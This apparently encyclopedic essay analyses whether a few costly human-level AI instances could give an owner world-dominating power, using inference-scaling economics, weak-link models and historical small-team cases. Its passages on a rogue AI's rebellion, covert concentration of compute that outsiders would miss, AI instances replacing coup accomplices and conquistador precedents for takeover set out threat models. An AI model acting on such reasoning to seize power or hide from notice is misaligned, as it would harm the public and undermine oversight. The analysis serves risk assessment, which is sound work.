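# Whether a few expensive human-level AI instances could give a decisive strategic advantage

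## What does the question mean, and why might only a few instances exist?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A state that could impose its will on every other state has this advantage even if it chooses not to use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if someone built a machine far more intelligent than people. The first AI systems able to match skilled professionals could cost so much to run that their owner, whether a government, a company or a smaller group, could run only a handful at a time. It is not obvious how much that handful could do, since people who worry that AI could produce a decisive lead often imagine a vast digital workforce doing research, running factories and fighting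 wars.

Bostrom's standard is very high, and an actor can have a great deal of power without meeting it. A country that reads its adversary's secret cables or fields better missiles has a lesser strategic advantage. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe in those years. Many arguments about AI and power establish only a lesser advantage. AI might help a spy agency break into a foreign ministry, for example, but anyone who claims this would lead to world domination must also explain why the victim could not recover, retaliate or catch up.

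### Human-level AI in late 2026

Human-level AI means AI that does cognitive work about as well as a skilled human professional. An instance is one running copy of a model working on a task. The owner of a trained model can run as many instances as the available chips can support. Each instance uses inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

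Some prominent people think AI has already reached or passed human level. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for AI with human breadth), "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Elon Musk then declared that superintelligence was here, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Even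 if the proof is confirmed, one theorem would not show how well the same model does an ordinary job.

Results from everyday work are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, did on its own research. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and at 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The same article reports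 that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

Outside AI research, the Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which an AI system's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for the company's Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, though these are a developer's figures for its own product and a rival's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies a stricter standard, which is how long a task can be before agents fail more than a fifth of the time. Using company data, he estimates about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, the standardised tests used to compare models, are 41 and 33 times as long,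 respectively. The systems of late 2026 therefore meet the definition for some kinds of work and fall well short of it for others.

### Ord's argument for scarcity

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the reason to expect expensive instances in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), which he revised that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. For years developers had improved their models mainly by pre-training, which meant building larger models and training them to predict more text. Late in 2024, reports emerged that pre-training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was yielding disappointing gains. At about the same time, OpenAI showed that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics when it used more computing power on each answer, an approach called inference scaling. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares pre-training to sending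 an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee longer to do the job.

The employer pays for the schooling once and for the extra hours every time. Ord's essay contains a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

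A developer therefore needs about 27 times as much inference compute (ten to the power of 1/0.7) to replace a tenfold increase in pre-training. But the bigger pre-trained model would also have needed roughly three times as much compute to run, because part of a larger training budget usually goes into making the model larger. The net increase is between eight and nine times, close to the tenfold penalty per use that Ord gives in the interview.

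Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, which the developer can use to run copies of the model once training ends. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that these chips could run "millions" of copies at once. But if the developer reached the new level of ability by raising inference compute a hundredfold, each copy would need a hundred times the computing power, so the same chips could run only a hundredth as many. Each copy would also cost more to run. Ord supposes that a transformative model is two generations beyond GPT-4, with each generation taking a hundred times more computing power. If that increase came from inference instead of pre-training, a system that would have cost $1 an hour to run could cost $10,000 an hour.

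At $1 an hour, human-level AI would be cheaper than almost any professional, and its owner could spend the profits on more chips to run more copies. At $10,000 an hour, it would be too expensive to start this cycle. Ord expects there may be a period in which human-level AI costs more than the people it could replace. He suggests asking the question job by job, since AI is already better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. He gives a small existing example, in which a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model produced as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

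In the October version, Ord points out that the owner could respond to the shortage by running the full number of instances more slowly, instead of running fewer. He reports Amodei's estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The total work done per day is the same either way, but the choice matters strategically. Many slow instances suit a problem that divides into parts, but they are of little help to a government that needs one difficult answer by the evening.

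Ord himself says that all of this is conditional. Inference scaling tends to hit plateaus beyond which more computing power doesn't help, and delaying a plateau takes research. Developers can also use the extra inference during training, by letting a model reason at length and then training a successor to reach the same answers without the long reasoning. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating a version of this cycle, and its final network played at a professional level without searching through future moves. If the method worked as well for language models, much of the ability would become cheap to run, and instances would no longer be scarce. As of October 2025, no laboratory had visibly managed this, which Ord considered a reason for doubt.

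### From a million copies to ten

Amodei's "millions" is only a rough figure, but it is enough to estimate how far a developer's number of copies would have to fall before "a few" was accurate. The table starts from one million copies at Ord's illustrative price of $1 an hour and holds the number of chips constant.

| Rise in inference compute per instance | Instances on the same chips | Cost of one instance per hour |
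|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 | $1 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | $100 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 times | 10 | $100,000 |

If each instance uses a hundred times as much computing power, as in Ord's example, several million copies become tens of thousands, about the workforce of a large government agency. Getting from a million copies down to ten would require each instance to use 100,000 times the computing power it otherwise would. Ord mentions a factor of 100,000 as something an actor might attempt on a small number of important tasks, but he adds that a GPT-4-level model could probably not make good use of most of it. The largest spread he cites from a real product line is the factor of 10,000 between o3 and OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, which would reduce a million copies to a hundred.

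The premise is therefore hard to satisfy for a leading developer, or for a state that can commandeer a developer's data centres, and easier for anyone with less hardware. A group with a thousandth of the chips starts from a thousand copies, and if each copy needs a hundred times more inference compute, the group can run only ten. Scarcity in the strict sense is thus most plausible for small actors, who also have the least of the other resources needed to gain power.

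The best models of late 2026 are not scarce in this sense either. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. In another, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

### Too few chips, or a huge budget on a few tasks

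An owner with plenty of computing power may also choose to concentrate it on a handful of problems, and so run only a few expensive instances. From outside, this looks the same as a shortage of chips, because only a few expensive instances are running in both cases, but the owner is in a different position.

Ord's figures show how cheap concentration can be relative to a large developer's whole budget. He approximates the computing power that a model uses over its life as

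*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*<sub>post</sub> + *dNI*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), *D* the amount of training text, *C*<sub>post</sub> the cost of later training, *d* the number of questions users ask and *I* the length of each answer. For a model of GPT-4's class he puts *D* at about ten trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and *I* at about a thousand. With a single question, *d* equals one, and the answer could grow ten-billionfold before it matched the cost of pre-training. What limits the owner here is the plateau, the point at which the model can no longer turn extra computing power into a better answer.

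High running costs affect which actors are most worrying. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, finds high costs reassuring because a rogue AI could not find enough computing power to run the instances that a rebellion would take. His inference assumes that a rebellion takes many instances, which is the point in dispute. Ord is most concerned that an AI company, or the government of the country where it is based, might decide to use a million times the normal amount of inference on some important piece of work. He adds that outsiders might never notice, because the total would be no more than a million ordinary users consume. He also says that high running costs make a stolen model much less useful to someone who wants to serve customers with it, but do little to stop a thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons.

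A mild form of concentration already occurs inside OpenAI. OpenAI puts its median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. Much of this use is spread across several agents, however. Infobae reports that two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. An owner who chooses to concentrate resources on a few expensive instances usually also has many cheaper ones to gather material beforehand and check results afterwards. If such an owner gained a great advantage, it would be hard to tell how much of it came from the few expensive instances.

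### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was both expensive and hard to get. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists it at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access at launch for defensive security work, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

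Anthropic said it held the model back purely for safety, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that sceptics suspected the company could not have handled the demand. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* takes the security risk seriously but also gives two commercial reasons for limiting the release. Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing customers, and a narrow release made it harder for competitors to train their own models on the new model's answers. This argument from incentives does not show what Anthropic's managers actually considered.

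Later events support both accounts. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, for general use, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That fits the safety explanation. But Quartz (2026) noted that ordinary subscriptions would include the model for only two weeks, after which users would need credits until supply caught up with demand, so capacity was still limited. By November Anthropic was offering the same underlying model at the same price in two versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations may use Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of the safeguards. A shortage of chips cannot explain this difference in access, though it may still have played a part in April.

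Mythos Preview was never limited to a few instances. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, which would buy 800 billion output tokens at the listed price. A fivefold price per token is also far below a factor of 100,000, even allowing for the extra tokens a model may spend on hard tasks. The case is better evidence that a developer can restrict a powerful model to chosen users than that a shortage of chips would limit its use.

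### Three positions

Some people think a few instances would be enough, because a few superior plans, intrusions or discoveries could decide a contest between states. Others think it would take many instances, because domination depends on armies, agencies and industries that a few could not staff. A third view is that a few instances matter mainly because they lead to many, by finding cheaper methods or earning the money to run millions of them.

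## What would a few instances add to the experts a state already has?

A major state already employs thousands of able planners, hackers and scientists. If human-level AI works about as well as they do, adding ten instances would be like hiring ten more experts, and no government has come to dominate the world that way. Anyone who thinks a few instances would be enough has to answer this objection before discussing particular plans, intrusions or discoveries.

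### Ten more recruits

The United States already has a large cyber staff. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found 60,763 military and civilian personnel and 9,501 contractors in Defense Department organisations that conduct cyberspace operations. Many of them are not hackers in the usual sense. About 20,000 belong to Air Force communications squadrons, which run and secure the department's own networks. The organisations aligned with US Cyber Command have 14,542 personnel and 6,285 contractors. A Pentagon official told a Senate committee that the 133 teams planned for the command's main missions would have nearly 6,200 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

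GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had 7,549 full-time-equivalent staff in March 2024, according to the *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

An AI instance can run for all 168 hours of the week, so at human speed and quality it does the work of 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. Ten instances do the work of 42 people, or about 0.8% of the staff of a hypothetical organisation with 5,000 employees. If they think ten times as fast as people, they do the work of 420, or 8.4%. The table shows the same calculation for real organisations.

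| Organisation | Staff | Added by ten instances at human speed | Added by ten instances at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative agency | 5,000 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| GCHQ (ISC) | 7,549 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Cyber Command organisations, with contractors (GAO) | 20,827 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| UK Joint Intelligence Organisation (ISC) | 116 | 36% | 362% |

GCHQ grew by 387 people in the year to March 2024, so ten instances working at human speed would add less than it gains in six weeks at that rate.

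The last row looks very different because the Joint Intelligence Organisation is tiny. It writes assessments for the top of the British government, and ten fast instances would do more than three times the work of its staff. But its analysts depend on what much larger agencies collect, and adding analysts wouldn't increase that. The organisation produced 235 papers in 2023/24, and ministers would gain little from three times as many unless the new ones were better.

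The price of the instances strengthens the objection. At Ord's illustrative $10,000 an hour, ten instances running all year would cost about $875 million. The Joint Intelligence Organisation spent £9.5 million on its entire staff in 2023/24, so 42 people at its average pay would cost less than £4 million. A government paying that much for a few instances must expect them to provide something that more staff would not.

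This sum assumes that an hour of an instance's work is worth an hour of an employee's and that the work can be divided freely. It also ignores the time an instance would spend waiting for people to reply. In some contests, strength grows faster than numbers. Under Lanchester's square law of combat, for example, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. Instances could also be slower than people. At a tenth of human speed, the slow end of the range that follows from Ord's figures, ten instances would do the work of about four employees.

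If the calculation is roughly right, it supports the view that an advantage takes many instances. An owner would need about 1,200 instances at human speed to double a staff of 5,000. The 10,000 instances that remain after a hundredfold rise in inference compute would do the work of 42,000 people.

The objection is also specific to large states. A group of twenty people that acquired ten instances would roughly triple its workforce, but would still be about half the size of the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

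### One weak step can spoil the whole

Adding up hours makes sense when each worker's output stands alone. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled a different kind of work, in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the rubber seals known as O-rings, failed in the cold. Leaving out the terms for capital and the size of the firm, the model is a product:

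*P* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>n</sub>

Here *n* is the number of steps, and each *q* is the average share of the product's value that survives a step. In the simplest reading, *q* is the probability that the step succeeds, and *P* is the probability that the whole undertaking succeeds.

Suppose an operation has ten steps that must all succeed. The state's people succeed at eight of them 99% of the time and at the other two only half the time, so the whole operation succeeds 23% of the time. If a few instances raise the success rate of the two weak steps to 99%, the operation succeeds 90% of the time. A few instances could therefore nearly quadruple the success rate of an organisation that may employ thousands of people.

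The result depends on choosing the right steps. If the owner uses the instances to make the eight strong steps perfect, the probability rises only from 0.23 to 0.25. Fixing just one of the two weak steps raises it to 0.46. An owner who picked two of the ten steps at random would have a 1 in 45 chance of picking both weak ones. Real organisations often disagree about where their problems are.

A large agency can often make up for lower skill with more people or more attempts. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain, so that two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one. That is plausible for chefs, but an agency can often assign several people to the same weak step. If seven people each have an even chance of completing it, and someone can tell which of them got it right, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. The agency could also repeat the whole operation.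 Nine independent attempts, each with a 0.23 chance of success, give about the same 0.90 chance of at least one success as a single attempt with the weak steps repaired. A few instances therefore help most when nobody can check the work halfway and a failure rules out another try, as when a failed intrusion alerts the target.

The example also depends on why the state's own people succeed only half the time. If the best specialists in the world would do no better, a human-level instance would not either, so the example works for strictly human-level AI only if the state is short of people with that skill. Shortages do occur. According to the ISC, GCHQ wanted to recruit 1,131 people in 2023/24, lowered the target to 911 because it lacked the capacity to recruit and vet that many, and hired 774. Those figures do not show which skills were missing, or whether any of the gaps was holding up something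 important.

Kremer's model implies that skilled workers are worth more alongside other skilled workers. If the eight ordinary steps each had a 0.8 chance of success instead of 0.99, fixing the two weak steps would raise the overall chance of success from 0.04 to only 0.16. This is a reason to worry less about small groups, which are unlikely to have good people for all the remaining steps.

In a variation on the model, workers perform tasks in order and can discard faulty items along the way. Kremer finds that the most skilled workers belong at the end, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he did the face and hands. A government with few instances might likewise have its staff gather information and write drafts, and use an instance for the final judgement.

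*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) notes that economists have used the same weak-link reasoning to argue that bottlenecks can limit AI's contribution to productivity. Once the two weak steps are at 0.99, something else becomes the limit. If the operation also needs an eleventh step with a 30% chance of success, such as persuading a president to act, it works only 27% of the time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes the related point that when the steps in a job depend on one another, the share of them that AI can do is a poor guide to its effect on the occupation. Similarly, the share of an operation's steps that AI can do does not show whether a few instances would be useless or decisive.

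Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent. If a shared cause makes the two weak steps always fail together, the original operation succeeds 46% of the time instead of 23%, so the instances have less room to improve it.

### Problems too hard for most people

Some problems need only one success. A code either has a usable flaw or it doesn't, and one person who finds it is enough. If each independent try has probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is:

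1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A thousand tries with a 0.001 chance each have a 0.63 chance of at least one success. Three tries with a 0.3 chance each have a 0.66 chance. If the problem is beyond everyone who works on it, *p* is zero and more tries don't help.

Three excellent minds can thus match a thousand ordinary ones when each of the three is 300 times as likely to succeed per try as one of the thousand. Much of the worry about a few instances rests on this intuition. But an instance with that advantage over a state's specialists would not be human-level on this problem in any ordinary sense.

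The argument is stronger if the instances match only the state's best people, who may be very few. Suppose a government has three mathematicians, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and adds ten equally good instances. The probability that at least one succeeds rises from 0.66 to 0.99. That is a large gain from human-level AI, but it assumes that the instances fail independently. Copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If all ten succeed or fail together, they add only one independent attempt, and the probability rises only to 0.76.

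Dependence between tries can hurt a large search even more. A thousand searchers might all use one method, which has a 10% chance of being workable. If it is workable, each try has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but the thousand tries together succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 63% if they were independent. A state with thousands of experts who trained in the same departments may be getting fewer independent tries than it has experts.

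In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, apply this kind of reasoning to defence and conclude in favour of large numbers of attempts. They consider problems that need advanced expertise from several fields but whose solutions are cheap to check, such as designing shaped charges, breaking codes or detecting submarines. A very efficient team of six or so experts might produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. By their estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At that price, it makes sense to use agents even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good team's chance of success.

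Their calculations assume that instances are cheap. At $10,000 an hour, $300 buys less than two minutes of one instance's time. In the example comparing three strong tries with a thousand weak ones, the strong tries are the better purchase only if each costs less than about 330 times as much as a weak one. That would still be true if a strong try used a hundred times as much inference compute, but not if it used ten thousand times as much.

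The time needed to check answers can reverse this. If an expert needs a week to judge whether a proposed war plan would work, checking a thousand proposals takes about twenty years of expert time, while checking three takes three weeks. A few strong instances therefore suit problems whose answers are hard to verify, but it is also hardest on those problems to tell whether an instance has done better than the staff.

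### Results that others can use

An instance might also work on something every employee can use, such as a better translation tool or a method for finding faults in code. The value of such reusable output depends more on how many people use it than on the hours spent making it. Suppose ten instances produce tools that save each of 5,000 employees two hours a week. The tools save 10,000 hours a week, equal to the work of 250 full-time employees, while the instances could have supplied the labour of only 42 workers directly. The tools would be the better use of the instances if they saved each employee more than about twenty minutes a week.

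But human toolmakers multiply their work in the same way. GCHQ put 19% of its effort into engineering in March 2024, according to the ISC. If effort follows headcount, that is about 1,430 people, and ten instances at human speed would add 3% to their work. Reuse makes every good toolmaker more valuable, human or AI. It gives a few instances a special role only if they make something the existing engineers could not, or make it enough sooner to matter.

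The calculation also assumes that people adopt the result, which GAO reports can be hard even within one department. The Pentagon moved towards shared cyber training, with the Army in charge of the curriculum for cyber defence analysts, but the services went on to develop their own courses, which may duplicate one another. Digital results spread more easily than courses, though some of the same habits can slow the adoption of a tool that changes how people work. Some results don't need a large staff to adopt them. A small team could make very good use of a method for breaking a widely used code until the rival noticed and changed the code.

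### Work that has to be done in order

In some work each step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up. If a problem takes 2,000 hours of sequential reasoning, a person working 40 hours a week needs 50 weeks to solve it. An AI instance that reasons at human speed but works around the clock needs about 12 weeks, and one that runs at ten times human speed needs just over eight days.

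A government could get part of this gain with human analysts by having them work in shifts and hand over their notes. That would bring the time down towards 12 weeks, with some loss at each handover. The further reduction to eight days comes from faster thought, which shift work can't provide.

Few real projects consist only of thinking. If half of the 50 weeks is spent waiting for laboratory tests and official approvals, the fast instance cuts the total to just under 26 weeks. Making the instance another hundred times faster would save only a few more days. There are also limits on how much research can run in parallel, but these delays affect a single fast worker as much as a crowd.

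The heavy use of computing power that makes instances scarce may also make them slow, if most of it goes into one very long chain of reasoning. At a tenth of human speed, an instance running nonstop would need more than two years for the 2,000-hour problem, which a person would finish in one. If the computing power instead goes into many attempts side by side, from which the system picks the best, an instance can be expensive without being slow. The argument from speed therefore depends on how the instances use their computing power.

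### What "human-level" may leave out

If a state already has a large and competent staff, an instance that is strictly human-level helps most where a particular skill is scarce. Claims that it would help much more tend to assume additional abilities, such as a far better chance of solving a hard problem or thinking ten times faster than a human. The term "human-level" can obscure these assumptions because it describes the quality of a piece of work but leaves out much about the worker, including speed.

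Instances could add breadth, for example. A skilled professional usually knows one or two fields well, while a model can have useful knowledge of dozens. Generous and colleagues cite research by Sourati and Evans on discoveries that combined ideas from different specialities. When several human links separated the researchers who knew the relevant ideas, important discoveries in materials science came more than 50% later on average, and over a decade later in some cases. An instance that knew both fields would not have to wait for the experts to meet, and it might see something that a thousand specialists had missed even if it were no better than a professional in either field. However, no person has professional knowledge of every field, so this advantage comes from an ability that exceeds any individual's.

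An owner can copy an instance along with everything it is currently working on, so ten instances can all start with the same information. Ten instances also have fewer colleagues to keep informed, with 45 possible pairs among them compared with 861 among 42 people. The benefit depends on each instance holding the relevant material reliably, and is much smaller if instances lose track during a long job or have to start again after each one.

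A few instances could matter greatly to anyone planning a coup or a surprise attack, because they could replace people who might reveal the plan. If each of 42 participants independently has a 1% chance of giving it away in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. If two people and ten instances can do the same work, the chance that one of the people gives it away is about 2%. That figure excludes the risk from engineers who run the data centre and might read the instances' records, and from a rival who could learn the whole plan by stealing a copy. Still, a group that needs few accomplices can attempt things that a larger one cannot, even if none of its AI systems is cleverer than a person.

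Uneven ability matters most, and it can support either side of the argument. If a project required one job at which OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time and another at which they succeed 25% of the time, agents working alone would complete both only about 20% of the time, assuming the results were independent. An instance with uneven abilities would therefore still need people to cover the steps it is weak at.

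A system that has only just reached the professional standard at its weakest important task will probably be well beyond it at its strongest. Someone who believes a few instances could give a decisive advantage can reasonably argue that the first human-level systems will be like this. But the claim is then about superhuman ability at a decisive step, with people or cheaper systems doing the rest. A high average score across ordinary jobs is weak evidence of that ability. Better evidence would be an instance solving a problem that a state's best specialists had failed to solve after years of work, followed by signs that the solution had removed the main obstacle to something they wanted to do.

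## Do small elite human teams show that a few can be decisive?

Small groups of people have sometimes had effects far out of proportion to their numbers. A few mathematicians broke Germany's ciphers, a few physicists worked out how to build an atomic bomb, and a few hundred Spaniards overthrew empires. These examples suggest that a few AI instances might do the same, but in each one a second group, usually hundreds or thousands of times larger, turned the first group's critical thinking into a result.

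### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

The breaking of Enigma before the Second World War is a clear example of a few people defeating a great power's security. Germany's armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the substitution of letters at every keystroke. Welchman, in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, recalls that a team of three Polish mathematicians, led by Marian Rejewski, read Enigma messages for years before the war. French intelligence helped them by buying documents about the machine from a German official.

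Breaking Enigma did not save Poland. In December 1938 the Germans gave Enigma operators five wheels to choose from instead of three, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60. The Poles understood the change, but they now needed about ten times as many codebreaking machines, which they could not afford. They gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939, and Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland that autumn.

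Many people at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking headquarters, doubted that German codes were worth trying to break. According to *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021), the veteran codebreaker Frank Birch remembered hearing at the start of the war that all of them were unbreakable. Alan Turing disagreed. He designed the bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for Enigma settings, and Gordon Welchman soon improved it. *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* (Sale) quotes an assessment that Turing was at first the only cryptographer who thought naval Enigma worth tackling, and that if anyone was indispensable to the naval section, he was.

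Turning these ideas into daily intelligence took a large workforce. Smith reports that 8,955 people worked at Bletchley Park in January 1945, and that about 10,000 more worked for the Y Service, whose radio stations intercepted the messages. Each bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, and by 1945 the agency had access to 332 bombes, over 100 of them in the United States. About 400 people ran a punched-card index of old messages, which helped codebreakers guess the wording of new ones. If twenty people supplied the essential ideas, there were roughly 950 other workers for each of them.

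The codebreakers could do little without support staff. In *Letter to Winston Churchill* (October 1941), Turing, Welchman and colleagues went over their superiors' heads to complain that staff shortages were holding up their work. Their requests included 20 clerks and 20 typists, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. Churchill ordered his chief of staff to give them everything they wanted.

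In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992), a Bletchley Park veteran, reports that German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. Bletchley Park broke naval Enigma that June, which let the British route convoys around the submarines, and losses averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. He also believes that intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, codenamed Ultra, was all that kept the German general Erwin Rommel from exploiting his victory at Gazala and taking Egypt in the summer of 1942.

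Ultra was less useful when Britain lacked the forces to act on it. The British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete in May 1941 and still lost the island. They won at Alamein in October 1942, but Hinsley thinks their superiority of about five to one in tanks and in the air mattered more than Ultra. The Germans could also end this advantage without knowing that the British had it. When German submarines returned to the north Atlantic in the autumn of 1942, they used a new Enigma key, and Allied losses rose steeply until Bletchley Park broke the key in December.

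Hinsley concluded that the Allies would have won without Ultra, but later. He thought the invasion of France might have been delayed from 1944 to 1946, and the British Academy records his view that Ultra shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two. John Ferris, who wrote an official history of GCHQ, thinks the public often overrates Bletchley Park, according to the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*. He told CNN, in an interview reported by MyJoyOnline, that intelligence never wins a war on its own because "you have to have force". Neither historian thinks Ultra decided who won, but it gave a very large strategic advantage to an alliance that had the ships, aircraft and armies to use it.

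Many of Bletchley Park's staff set up machines, punched cards or typed, work that an ordinary computer now does for almost nothing. A modern codebreaking effort might therefore need far fewer people to turn a discovery into finished intelligence. It would still need someone to collect the messages and a navy to move the convoys.

### The Manhattan Project

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Their memorandum persuaded the British government to look into the idea. In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered about ten theorists at Berkeley, in California, to work out how to design the bomb. But the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, employed 130,000 people and cost $2 billion, according to figures Smith cites.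 Even if a hundred theorists were essential, they made up less than a thousandth of the workforce.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. The uranium bomb was complete except for its uranium by May 1945, but the plants did not deliver enough until July. Better theorists could not have shortened that wait by improving the design. They might have found a cheaper way to enrich uranium, but using it would have required building a different plant.

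The plutonium bomb better supports the idea that a few people can matter. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, discovered that the simple design they had planned would not work with plutonium from the Hanford reactors. They had to develop a much harder one, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium inwards from all sides. Without it, one of the project's two enormous investments in nuclear material would have produced nothing usable for years. This intellectual problem held up the rest of the plutonium work, but solving it was worthwhile only because the reactors existed.

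The atomic bomb changed the balance of power more than anything Bletchley Park did, but even the American monopoly on it fell short of a decisive advantage. Klaus Fuchs, one of the theorists at Los Alamos, helped end that monopoly by passing details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence.

### Special operations

In a commando raid, the small group both plans and fights. William McRaven, a Navy SEAL officer who later commanded all US special operations forces, studied eight operations, from the German assault on the Belgian fort of Eben Emael in 1940 to the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), his theory is that a weaker force can win by gaining "relative superiority" over a larger enemy at a decisive moment and then keeping it. The attackers do this with a simple plan that they conceal well, rehearse often and carry out quickly. The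 Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Building upon McRaven's Foundation* credits the theory with guiding a generation of special operations forces.

Fewer than a hundred German soldiers landed gliders on top of the fort at Eben Emael. They disabled many of its guns with shaped charges, which focus an explosion's force on a small area and which the defenders had never faced. The garrison was several times larger, but it surrendered the next day after regular German troops arrived. The raid helped open the way into Belgium, but conquering the country took an army and eighteen days of fighting.

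The raid on Son Tay, another of McRaven's cases, went almost as well but freed no one. In November 1970, 56 American soldiers landed at a prison camp in North Vietnam to rescue American prisoners. They had rehearsed for months, and they took the camp in under half an hour without losing anyone, but the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners in July. As in Kremer's weak-link model, a failure at one step made success at the others worthless.

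CNA (2020), an American defence research organisation, notes that McRaven's theory has drawn criticism and inspired rival theories. In *Special Operations and Strategy*, James Kiras argues that special operations have strategic effects over time and in combination with conventional forces, challenging the tradition of the "great raid" that decides a war by itself. His account fits Eben Emael, where the attackers had to be superior for only a day because a much larger force was coming to relieve them. A few AI instances might likewise help their owner seize something by surprise, but the owner would need other means to keep it.

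### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In a few cases the small group ended up in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the future of AI, describes three of them in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and conquered it. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports that gave Portugal control over much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

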